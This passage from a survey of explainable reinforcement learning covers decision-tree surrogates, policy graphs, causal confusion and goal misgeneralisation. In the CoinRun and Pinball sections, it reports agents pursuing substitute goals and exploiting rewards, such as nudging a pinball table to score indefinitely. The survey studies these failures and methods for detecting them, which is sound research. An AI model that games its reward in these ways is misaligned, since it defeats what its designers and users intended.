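Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on four tasks, including toy Pong, a simplified game in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen; cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright; and half-cheetah, a simulated running robot.

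| Task | Return of the network | Return of the tree | Nodes in the tree | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 | 385 |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 | 16 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 | 2 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 | 4,879 |

Each node in a tree is either a test or an action, so the number of rules is the number of action nodes. The first three returns are the highest possible. In Atari Pong, DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same return as VIPER. Bastani and colleagues attribute VIPER's smaller tree to its accuracy in states where a mistake greatly reduces the return.

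A person can easily read the two rules for cart-pole, but not the 385 rules for Pong. The researchers mainly wanted trees that software could check, and size matters less for that. A human reader would probably prefer VIPER's smaller Pong tree, which has 64 rules and scores 20 points, compared with 21 for the larger tree.

### What later trees improved

Ordinary decision trees test one feature at a time, so they represent some policies poorly. The throttle agent from the second section opens the throttle fully when 2x + y is at least 1. If states are spread evenly, the best single test on one feature (x above 0.25) is wrong for an eighth of them. Adding more tests produces a staircase that follows the sloping boundary more closely but never exactly. Several later methods allow tests on weighted sums of features, so the single test "2x + y ≥ 1" is correct for every state. Saulières describes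 one such tree, by Dai and colleagues, that needed 1.1% as many parameters as the agent's network. These tests are harder to read because the reader has to weigh several features at once.

For agents that see game images, Sieusahai and Guzdial extracted the characters and objects in each image, with their positions, and used these as the tree's features. MoËT extends VIPER with separate trees for different regions of the state space, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act together. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAgger's, do not offer the best balance between size and performance.

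*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that VIPER and MoËT imitate an existing expert, so they perform poorly when a tree cannot represent that expert well, even though a different solution to the same task might fit into a small tree. Some researchers therefore train a tree directly on the task. Saulières lists 10 works that do this and 17 that fit a tree to a finished policy. Trees can also learn to recognise unwanted actions, as a later section describes.

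### Drawing the policy as a graph

A tree gives the action for each region but not what happens next. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Topin and Veloso (2019) proposed a summary that shows both, called an abstracted policy graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike, and each arrow gives the probability of moving from one group to another.

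The method starts with a record of transitions, drops those in which the present policy would act differently, and sorts the rest by action. It then looks for features that divide a group into states with different prospects. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the importance within a group is

I = (q₀ − q₁) · √(p₀ · p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average values V of the states where the feature is 0 and 1, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of those states. The algorithm finds the feature with the largest importance in any group, ignoring the sign, and splits that group in two by that feature. It repeats this until every importance is below a threshold.

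Suppose the car holds its speed in 100 recorded states. A lower limit lies ahead in 20 of them, with an average value of 8, and the other 80 have an average value of 9.5. The importance is 1.5 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the algorithm creates one group for holding speed on a clear road and another for holding speed with a lower limit ahead. Together with a third group for braking, they might form this graph:

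| From | To clear road, hold | To lower limit ahead, hold | To brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, hold | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Lower limit ahead, hold | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Brake | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The car always brakes for a lower limit here. If the second row had a large number in its first column, an operator would see that the car often passes such signs without braking.

Topin and Veloso tested the method on PrereqWorld, a model of a production task in which some items require others as ingredients. Each feature records whether the agent has an item, and each action is an attempt to make one. In one graph, the agent made item 1 whenever it had items 2 and 3, its exact ingredients. An operator who knows the recipe can check such a rule quickly.

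With 15 items and therefore 32,768 combinations, the method needed data from only 10% of the states to classify features correctly as important or unimportant more than 93% of the time. With data from 80%, it was right 98.7% of the time. The graphs also stayed small as the number of states increased from 32 to about a billion, with the number of groups growing more slowly than the number of items.

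These tests used policies computed exactly, without neural networks, in a world whose features are all 0 or 1. A feature such as speed must first be converted to 0 or 1 using a cut-off, such as "above 50 km/h", and the choice of cut-offs partly determines the groups. The method also covers only policies that always take the same action in the same state. Predictions several steps ahead became less accurate when chance affected the outcome of actions, because the arrows average over all the states in a group.

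The importance formula can also miss rare conditions. If the road is icy in 1% of the states where the car holds its speed, the square root is only about 0.1. Even if ice lowers the value by 4.46, the importance is 0.44, which is below the threshold, so the icy states stay in the same group as the dry ones.

### From Shapley values to a simple model

SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, uses SHAP values to find the states where a policy switches between two actions. It computes the SHAP values of many recorded states, treats each state's values as a point, and sorts the points into two clusters, one for each action. A point about equally far from both cluster centres marks the boundary. SILVER looks up the states behind such points and fits a linear formula to them. For a cart-pole agent, the result was

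f = −0.193 · position − 0.523 · velocity − angle − angular velocity + 0.0014

The position and velocity describe the cart, and the other two features describe the pole. The formula divides the states into two regions, one for each direction the agent can push the cart.

With more than two actions, a state may lie near several clusters, so its position no longer shows which action the agent takes. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) therefore ran the policy on each boundary state and used the resulting action as the label. They tried this on agents they had trained to play two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, using three common algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C). A neural network first reduced the game images to 16 features.

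The method uses one cluster per action and finds one boundary state for each pair of clusters, which gives 36 states for the 9 actions of Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 actions of RoadRunner. So few states can easily miss parts of the policy. The clusters may also not match the actions, because the clustering never uses the actions. In the ten boundary states listed for the PPO agent in Ms. Pac-Man, the policy chose only two different actions, although the clusters are meant to represent nine.

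*ReShap*, by two of the same researchers, gave up the boundary states. It fits the simple models to all the states that the policy visited in 1,000 episodes, with the policy's own actions as labels. SHAP values now only describe which features matter, and they have no part in choosing the training data. *ReShap* also adds LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. This table gives the return of each simple model as a percentage of the original agent's return:

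| Game and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| RoadRunner, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

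The A2C agents in the two Atari games repeated a single action, so imitating them doesn't show that simple rules can summarise a policy. Logistic regression computes a separate score for each action and picks the highest. Linear regression instead predicts the number of the action and rounds it. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so linear regression picks the main engine for a state halfway between "left" and "right".

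The LunarLander rules are readable because the features are physical quantities. In the PPO agent's tree, for example, one path leads to firing the main engine if the craft is falling faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. However, the printed trees are simplified versions with at most three tests on each path, while the returns in the table come from the full trees.

### Can people read these trees?

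*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) questioned researchers' common assumption that trees are easy to understand, since one earlier tree method was published without any test on people. *ReShap* includes a study in which 50 participants received a tree and the feature values of four Ms. Pac-Man states, and worked out which action the tree would choose in each state. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

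The paper shows the answers, times and ratings only in charts, and its text doesn't give the share of correct answers or an average rating, so its conclusion that the method preserves human comprehension and trust is hard to assess. The study also had no comparison group that worked without a tree or with a different kind of model.

The questions do not fit the new tree. One question gives feature 2 as 6,188, feature 4 as 765 and feature 12 as 6,893, and these values lead to action 7 in the October 2025 tree. The first test in *ReShap*'s own tree uses feature 13, which the questions leave out. The participants may therefore have read the older tree.

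Even perfect answers would show only that people can compare a few numbers with thresholds. A neural network produced the 16 features, and nobody knows what feature 12 measures. A person can therefore follow the rule to action 7 without knowing whether a ghost was nearby.

### Rare states, and using the tree as the agent

The main objection to surrogates is that they can match the agent in common states but differ in the rare ones that matter. Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme example. The agent starts in the middle of a row of squares and has 30 steps. The best policy moves left and, one square before the end, steps down to collect a reward of 30. A surrogate that always moves left matches this policy in all but one of the 30 steps but gets a reward of 0. A surrogate that always moves right almost never matches it, yet collects a reward just below 30 at the other end.

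The mismatch between agreement and return also occurs with real agents. In *ReShap*'s tests on the LunarLander DQN agent, the tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states but earned less than half its return. Logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% of states but earned nearly twice the agent's return. A higher return may be welcome in a controller, but it is a fault in an explanation, which should reproduce a weak agent's poor performance. Qian and colleagues also found this mismatch in the Atari games, where a model with 82.9% agreement played badly and one with 54.7% outperformed the original agent.

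A single agreement figure can hide the problem, so it helps to look at each region separately. In the printed *ReShap* tree for Ms. Pac-Man, one region contains 76,141 states, and the agent took action 7 in 99.7% of them. The other 242 states could be harmless or could be moments when a ghost was close. VIPER's weights reduce this risk but cannot remove it, because they apply only to states that some episode reached and come from the original agent's Q-values. If the agent has not learned that a situation is dangerous, the weight there will be small.

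A surrogate can also have faults that the agent lacks. Bastani and colleagues used software to search for positions in toy Pong where a decision-tree surrogate would lose. They found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree moved the paddle back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not make this mistake, so anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly blamed the network for it.

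A decision tree can run the system itself instead of explaining a network that does. Its rules are then the policy, and its faults are real faults that someone can repair. Bastani and colleagues added one test at the top of their tree for a toy version of Pong, so that it chose a safer action in the region where it had failed. They ran the check again and proved that the tree never loses from any starting position in the upper half of the screen, provided that the ball moves at or above a minimum vertical speed. Each check took less than five seconds. They could not say whether the network had other losing positions.

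This proof needs an exact model of how the ball moves. The researchers had none for Atari Pong, so they computed how far the state could change before the tree chose a different action, which is close to what STACHE measures. Checking the tree took under three seconds for each of five states. For a neural network trained on the same features, a standard checking tool took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of these states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

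A tree that replaces the original agent may collect less reward, as in LunarLander, and can copy a flaw in that agent's objective. Bastani and colleagues wanted a stable cart-pole controller, meaning one that returns the pole to upright and keeps it there. The network and the tree both earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable, because the reward required only that the pole not fall too far. The researchers had to train a new tree to imitate a classical control method that guarantees stability.

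## Why do agents rely on inputs that mislead them in new scenarios?

The cart-pole controllers were unstable because they were not rewarded for stability. An agent can also learn a bad rule from a good reward when two inputs always change together during training and only one of them is a sound reason to act.

The first section described two driving agents that both brake in time for a lower limit, one because of the limit and the other because of the sign. Suppose the state has only two features. L is 1 if the next limit is lower than the current one, and S is 1 if any sign is ahead. Otherwise they are 0. The agent brakes with strength

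a = w₁·L + w₂·S

and the right strength is always equal to L. If every sign on the training routes lowers the limit, L and S are always equal, so the agent brakes with strength (w₁ + w₂)·L. Any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect braking. Three of the possible agents are:

| Scenario | In training? | L | S | Right braking | Limit agent (w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0) | Sign agent (w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1) | Mixed agent (both 0.5) |
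|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sign lowers the limit | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign raises the limit | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Limit falls, but a lorry hides the sign | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The three agents collect the same return on the training routes, however long they train there. They can be distinguished only in the last two scenarios, where L and S differ.

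The agent's final weights depend on the training method. Suppose both weights start at 0 and gradient descent reduces the squared error in the braking. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so the two weights grow equally and training produces the mixed agent. Now suppose the software records a sign as 3 instead of 1. The sign's weight grows three times as fast, and training ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, because 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1. When a sign raises the limit, this agent brakes with a strength of 0.9. It relies mostly on the sign because of the scale used to record it, which has nothing to do with whether a sign is a good reason to brake.

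*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) uses the term causal confusion for an agent's reliance on correlations that may not hold in every state. In one of its examples, a medical system learns that arm pain is associated with heart attacks and recommends emergency care for a patient with a minor arm injury. Whether a feature is useful can depend on the scenario, since the system should ignore arm pain in a patient who is having a heart attack but needs it to treat an injured arm.

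### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in new conditions. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but behaves as if it were maximising a different reward from the one used in training. The researchers consider the second failure potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach very bad states.

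Their main experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left of a level and must pass obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Although the training levels varied, the coin's position did not, so agents could get as much reward by learning to move right as by learning to get the coin.

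The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated this training and measured how often the agent got a randomly placed coin. The trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, presumably because the coin often lies on the way to the right. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it.

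Langosco and colleagues also estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident. Their trained agents hit it more often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Without such a baseline, a success rate cannot show what an agent is pursuing.

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more random levels reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But a little variety is not always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner, the mouse kept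 using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Features other than position can also stand in for a goal. In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the agent chose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time (in 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way). The agent had learned to follow the colour, but nothing in training showed whether the colour or the shape defined the goal.

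In a third game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed one key for each. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn a substitute goal when it depends on simpler features than the real goal or is achieved more often. In this game, the agent collects keys more often than it opens chests.

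Deciding that an agent has kept its skills and changed its goal normally takes human judgement. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test, which compares two probabilities for the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R)·η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d)·η(d), summed over fixed rules d that map observations to actions

η is the probability assigned to each reward function or rule before seeing the path. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward is low and the first probability is, on average, higher than the second. On scripted paths in a small grid, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and about 7% for a path that was random until it met a memorised route. Both paths would earn little reward if the goal had moved. The sums are infeasible to compute in large environments,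 so for the games the researchers inferred each goal from the agent's behaviour.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the original CoinRun, every coin is at the end of its level by design, so its position was an obvious thing to vary. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a less obvious correlation in Pong, one of the most widely used test games. They discovered it with agents called SCoBots, which make decisions in steps that a person can read:

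1. A program extracts the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position and size.
2. Fixed formulas compute relations between the objects, such as the vertical distance between two of them.
3. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and VIPER, the method from the previous section, turns it into a decision tree.

In one state from Pong, the tree's decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent seemed largely to ignore the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames played by a random agent, the researchers measured a correlation of 99.6% between the vertical positions of that paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable input.

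To test this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing. The ball behaved as before, so a player who watched the ball should have coped. The scores of SCoBots and of ordinary neural network agents fell to about the level of random play. An invisible opponent also makes the image unfamiliar, which could confuse a neural network for other reasons. But agents also did badly in a second version, where the opponent stayed visible but stopped moving after returning the ball, even though a still paddle looks normal in any single frame.

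SCoBots trained without any information about the opponent scored 17.5 points on average in the normal game, where 21 is the maximum, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots with all inputs, so the misleading input was not necessary for a good score. The agents trained without it could also play against the invisible opponent. A second remedy was an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Without this reward, a random player would need about 2,200 steps to win its first point, and with it a beginning agent made a winning shot about every 820 steps. Agents trained with the extra reward did not rely on the opponent either.

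### Easier games, lower scores

After the Pong result, researchers from the same group tested whether many agents with high scores have similar faults. They used HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variations on Atari games, which they made by changing values in a game's memory while it runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) mostly used variations that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. An agent that fails on an easier game probably learned something other than how to play it, because added difficulty can't explain the failure.

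They measured the change in performance as

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

where M and M′ are the agent's scores in the original game and the variation, and R and R′ are the scores of a random player. If an agent's score falls from 30 to 12 and the random player's rises from 0 to 2, the change is (10 − 30)/30, or −67%. A change of −100% means the agent is no better than random.

The main test covered 32 variations of 17 games, with 30 episodes for each agent and variation. Every type of agent did significantly worse on the variations overall. These are some of the scores for three training algorithms, with the original game first:

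| Game | Variation | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | Player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout | All blocks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Fishing Derby | Fish are on different sides | 32 → −90 | 41 → −98 | 34 → 27 |
| Freeway | All cars are black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 |

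In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a road, so stopping the traffic should help. In one version with stopped cars, the IMPALA algorithm's score rose from 33 to 35, while the C51 algorithm's score fell from 32 to 0. In the other version, IMPALA's score fell to 11 and C51's rose to 34. Testing an agent on a single variation can therefore give the wrong impression of how well it adapts.

IMPALA's average score on the variations was still above that of human experts. But its performance fell by more than 50% in 10 of the 15 games on which the researchers had also tested people. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20%. Changes of colour didn't affect agents that receive a list of objects instead of an image, but these agents also did much worse after most changes to the gameplay.

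In the human test, about 130 people each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The Bank Heist variation is a poor example of a simplification, because it adds police cars that constantly chase the player. Participants always played the variation last, so practice may explain some of their gains, but probably not the whole difference between people and agents, since many agents fell to the level of random play.

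Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently learn shortcuts, choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. The score drops alone do not prove this, because different kinds of failure can cause them. The CoinRun agent still played well but pursued the wrong goal, whereas the Boxing agents scored about the same as a random player, which is closer to a capability failure. A network that has never seen a red boxer may produce meaningless outputs.

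An agent's score can also drop in a new scenario because of the reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to rescue her child, but Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points. HackAtari's variation of the game makes the monkeys harmless and may also remove the points for punching them. A lower score would then result from how the game awards points, not necessarily from a misleading input.

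### Searching for the states where a correlation misleads

A low score on a variation does not identify the input that caused it or the states where that input does harm. ReCCoVER, the method of Gajcin and Dusparic, looks for both before anyone deploys the agent:

1. Find critical states, defined as those with a higher value V than every state the agent could reach in one step. These tend to be moments just before a large reward.
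2. Train a second network that works with different sets of features. For each training episode, the program picks a set at random, hides the other features and tells the network which ones it can see. The result is a separate policy for each set.
3. In each critical state, force one feature to a different value and leave the others alone. This breaks the correlation between that feature and whatever normally determines it.
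4. Keep only the changed states that the agent has rarely seen. Their novelty is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the state occurs in a record of the agent's behaviour, or 1 if it never occurs. With the chosen threshold of 0.9, only states seen at most once remain, because two visits already give 0.71.
5. Run the original agent and all the separate policies from each changed state for a few steps. If one of these policies does much better than the agent, flag the state and propose that policy's features for similar states.

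The comparison in the last step is important because changing a feature can make a task impossible. If the passenger's destination moves somewhere the taxi cannot reach, every policy fails, so the agent's failure is not evidence that an input misled it. If a policy that ignores one feature succeeds, the task was possible and that feature probably misled the agent.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested the method on two agents in which they had deliberately created causal confusion. The first drives a taxi, as in the Taxi game from the second section, but also observes a description of the passenger that normally matches the destination. They randomised the destination feature during training, so the agent learned to use the description instead. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and tested each with an average of about nine changes. It flagged four states in which the taxi was about to drop off its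 passenger, one for each possible destination. It did not flag the states for picking up a passenger, where the destination doesn't matter.

The second agent drives behind another car towards a traffic light. It had learned to copy the car in front and ignore the light. ReCCoVER flagged the state in which the light is red but the car in front drives on. In that state the agent ran the light, which carries a penalty of 10 points, compared with 1 for waiting. A policy that used the light as an input and ignored the other car's action stopped correctly. But it would be a bad policy for the whole route, because the agent needs to know what the car in front is doing to avoid hitting it. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore proposed ignoring the other car's action only at a red light.

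ReCCoVER no longer flagged any state after both agents were retrained with the proposed features. However, the traffic agent's training environment was also changed so that the car in front sometimes ran a red light. This change breaks the correlation directly, as the randomly placed coins did in CoinRun, and may have been enough without the proposed features.

The tests show that the method can find a fault the researchers planted in problems with five or six features. Five features have 32 possible subsets, but the researchers trained policies for only four, all chosen with knowledge of the task. The cooling system from the fourth section has 36 features and about 69 billion subsets, so someone would have to guess which ones matter. Gajcin and Dusparic also examined the flagged states by hand to decide where the new feature set should apply, and they describe the work as exploratory. The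 search for critical states can also miss a state where a collision is close but avoidable, because such a state need not have a higher value than its neighbours.

### Could attribution have found these faults?

In the small braking example, whether Shapley values distinguish the three agents depends on the type of value used (see the third section). Suppose half of the training states have a sign ahead and half are open road. At a sign, all three agents brake with strength 1, compared with an average of 0.5. Conditional values are 0.25 for L and 0.25 for S for every agent. Marginal values for the sign agent are 0 for L and 0.5 for S, which shows that it relies on S alone. However, computing them requires running the agent on combinations of L and S that it never saw in training, which is already a small intervention on its input.

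The image-based agents were harder to diagnose. In Pong, the importance maps showed that the agent was sensitive to both paddles and the ball, which a sensible player would also watch, but not that it used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues drew gradient maps of the value estimate. The wall at the end of the level was at least as prominent as the coin, but they could not rule out that the coin also mattered.

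They then compared value estimates on 950 images with and without a coin, taken at different stages of a level. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimate was much higher at the end of the level. They also made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall should have stopped there, but it moved through the wall and continued right in all 114 cases. The value estimate, however, was highest just before the wall. The policy and the value estimate had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so even a perfect map of the value estimate would have given the wrong explanation of the agent's movements.

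Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the environment is the only way to show explicitly that such agents rely on shortcuts. This seems too strong, since the readable tree had pointed to the opponent's paddle before anyone changed Pong. Unlike the tree, the changed game measured how much the reliance mattered and showed that neural network agents, which have no tree to read, also failed without the paddle.

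To intervene, a tester must suspect which inputs to separate, unless a more general search for failures, covered in the next section, finds the problem. The tester also needs a simulator or a safe place to run the agent. A developer can easily add a rising speed limit to a simulated route. An auditor who has only recorded drives from the training routes cannot tell this way whether the agent responds to the sign or to the lower limit, because the two always appear together in the recordings.

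## How is unwanted behaviour found when nobody has described it in advance?

The tests in the previous section require someone to suspect a particular input, and often nobody does. The tester then has to both find the bad behaviour and recognise it. A person can recognise it by watching the agent or studying its attributions. A program needs a signal such as a crash, or a second, trusted policy to compare the agent with.

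### Choosing which moments to watch

Most of what an agent does is uneventful, so watching it for hours is a poor use of time. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) introduced an algorithm that selects a few short clips instead. It measures a state's importance by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, as in the first section. In experiments on Ms. Pac-Man, the algorithm ran the agent for 50 simulated games and kept five clips, replacing the least important one whenever it met a state with a larger gap. Each clip covered 40 consecutive states, so a viewer saw 200 in all.

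Suppose a car's reward includes a penalty of 50 for hitting a person, but nobody stepped into the road during training. With invented numbers for the person, and the earlier ones for the other situations, the gaps are:

| Situation | Gap in the agent's Q-values | Gap in the correct Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| Two seconds before a 50 zone | 4.46 | 4.46 |
| Distant lorry ahead | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Person stepping into the road | 0.3 | 50 |
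| Open road | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the summary has room for two clips, it shows the sign and the lorry. It leaves out the moment when the car drives on towards a person, because the agent never learned that this is dangerous. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the states people consider important. They suggest combining the importance values of several agents, which would help here only if one of them had learned about people in the road.

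The summary can also fill up with near-copies. If the car passes a hundred signs, the five states with the largest gaps may all show signs. A variant of the algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and can replace only that one. A new sign can then replace only another sign, so the lorry stays in the summary. The variant's summary of the weakest Ms. Pac-Man agent included a clip in which a ghost caught the agent, and viewers often mentioned that clip when they explained why they preferred another agent.

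Another weakness is that the worst action may be something no agent would consider. If the car could also reverse at speed, with a Q-value of −20 everywhere, every state would have a gap of more than 20, and the ranking would mostly reflect how bad reversing is. *I Don't Think So* (2021) therefore uses the difference between the best and second-best Q-values. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues for looking beyond such gaps, as the StarCraft II study did with its measures of confidence and value. HIGHLIGHTS is still a common baseline, for example in the user study of *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises policies in text.

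### Drawing situations that never occurred

Clips can show only what happened in the simulations. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead generated new states to suit a question about the agent. Their method has three steps:

1. Record 10,000 frames while the agent plays, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step.
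2. Train a network to compress each frame into 100 numbers and redraw it from them. The training gives most weight to the parts of the frame that the agent's output is sensitive to. It also penalises redrawn frames that change the agent's output.
3. Start from 100 random numbers and adjust them by gradient descent until the agent's Q-values for the redrawn frame meet a chosen target.

Adjusting the pixels directly does not work, because the search ends in images that look nothing like the game. One target is a smooth version of the highest Q-value:

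T = Σ qᵢ·exp(β·qᵢ) / Σ exp(β·qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the Q-value of action i, and β sets how closely T follows the maximum. For Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, T is 1.58 with β = 1 and 1.99 with β = 5. In a frame with a low T, the agent expects a poor return even from its best action. Another target is a large difference between the smooth maximum and a smooth minimum. Using it amounts to searching for important states, as Amir and Amir define them, without waiting for them to occur. The user can also ask for frames in which a particular action, such as braking, has a high value.

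The researchers tested whether the redrawn frames kept what the agent needed by having it play while seeing only those frames. In Pong it scored 14, the same as with the real frames. With frames from an ordinary compression network, which lost the small ball, it scored −8. In Q*bert, the score fell from 64 to 31 even with the improved network, so the redrawn frames are a less reliable guide to the agent in that game.

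The method exposed a fault in an agent that plays Seaquest, in which a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues generated frames that gave each action a high value. Many of the frames showed very little oxygen, whichever action they were generated for, although going up was the only sensible choice. When the researchers watched the agent play, it mostly died of suffocation, not collisions. Counting the causes of death would also have revealed this, but only if someone had thought to do it.

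In a driving simulator, Rupprecht and colleagues found that the frames that made an agent favour braking included empty roads, suggesting that it braked needlessly. They then trained another agent among pedestrians who crossed only when it was safe, and looked for frames in which it expected a low return. These frames showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. The researchers suspected that the agent did not recognise this danger, so they tested it among pedestrians who crossed while looking at their phones. It ran them over.

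A ranking by Q-values hides this kind of fault, and the researchers found it by noticing what was missing from the frames. Such an inference is fragile because the drawing network also learned from a world with careful pedestrians, so it may have been unable to draw a near-collision, whatever the agent had learned. The second simulation settled the question. The method therefore gave the researchers something to test, but only because they knew that pedestrians should be among the dangers.

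Generated frames can also show situations that could never occur in the game or on the road. Rupprecht and colleagues report that a generated frame differed from its nearest training frame in about 25% of its pixels on average, which shows that the frames are new but not that they are possible.

### A pinball agent that ignored the flippers

Attributions can also reveal a fault that nobody was looking for. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined a neural network that played Atari Pinball better than people do. (In psychology, "Clever Hans" refers to success that rests on a misleading cue.) They drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels in shares that add up to the output.

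After long training, the maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers, the paddles that hit the ball. This looked strange, so the researchers examined the games behind the maps. The agent moved the ball close to a switch without using the flippers, then nudged the virtual table so that the ball passed back and forth over the switch and scored indefinitely. A real machine would register a tilt after a few strong pushes, and the player would lose the ball. The Atari version also has a tilt threshold, but the agent stayed below it.

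The agent was maximising its reward correctly, so whether its behaviour was unwanted depends on what the designers wanted. The researchers could not have detected the problem from its score. They used the maps to choose which recordings to watch, and they needed to know how people play pinball to recognise that not using the flippers was odd.

Inspecting heat maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed SpRAy, which groups them automatically. It computes a map for every input, clusters similar maps, and shows a person the clusters. The clear successes of this method came from image classifiers. For one classifier, SpRAy separated four ways of recognising a horse:

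- a horse with its rider
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding
- a source tag in the corner of upright images
- a source tag in the corner of wide images

About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag. When the researchers pasted one onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. They had already found this fault by looking at individual maps, but SpRAy also found one they had missed when they inspected the maps for all 20 classes by hand. A second classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips the software had added at the edges to make the images square.

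Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied SpRAy to the Atari games, but they report that they discovered the nudging through individual heat maps and the recordings. Clustering is suited to faults that affect only some inputs. An agent that nudges the table in every game might produce one large cluster, and a person would still have to recognise it as suspicious.

### How many clean runs are enough?

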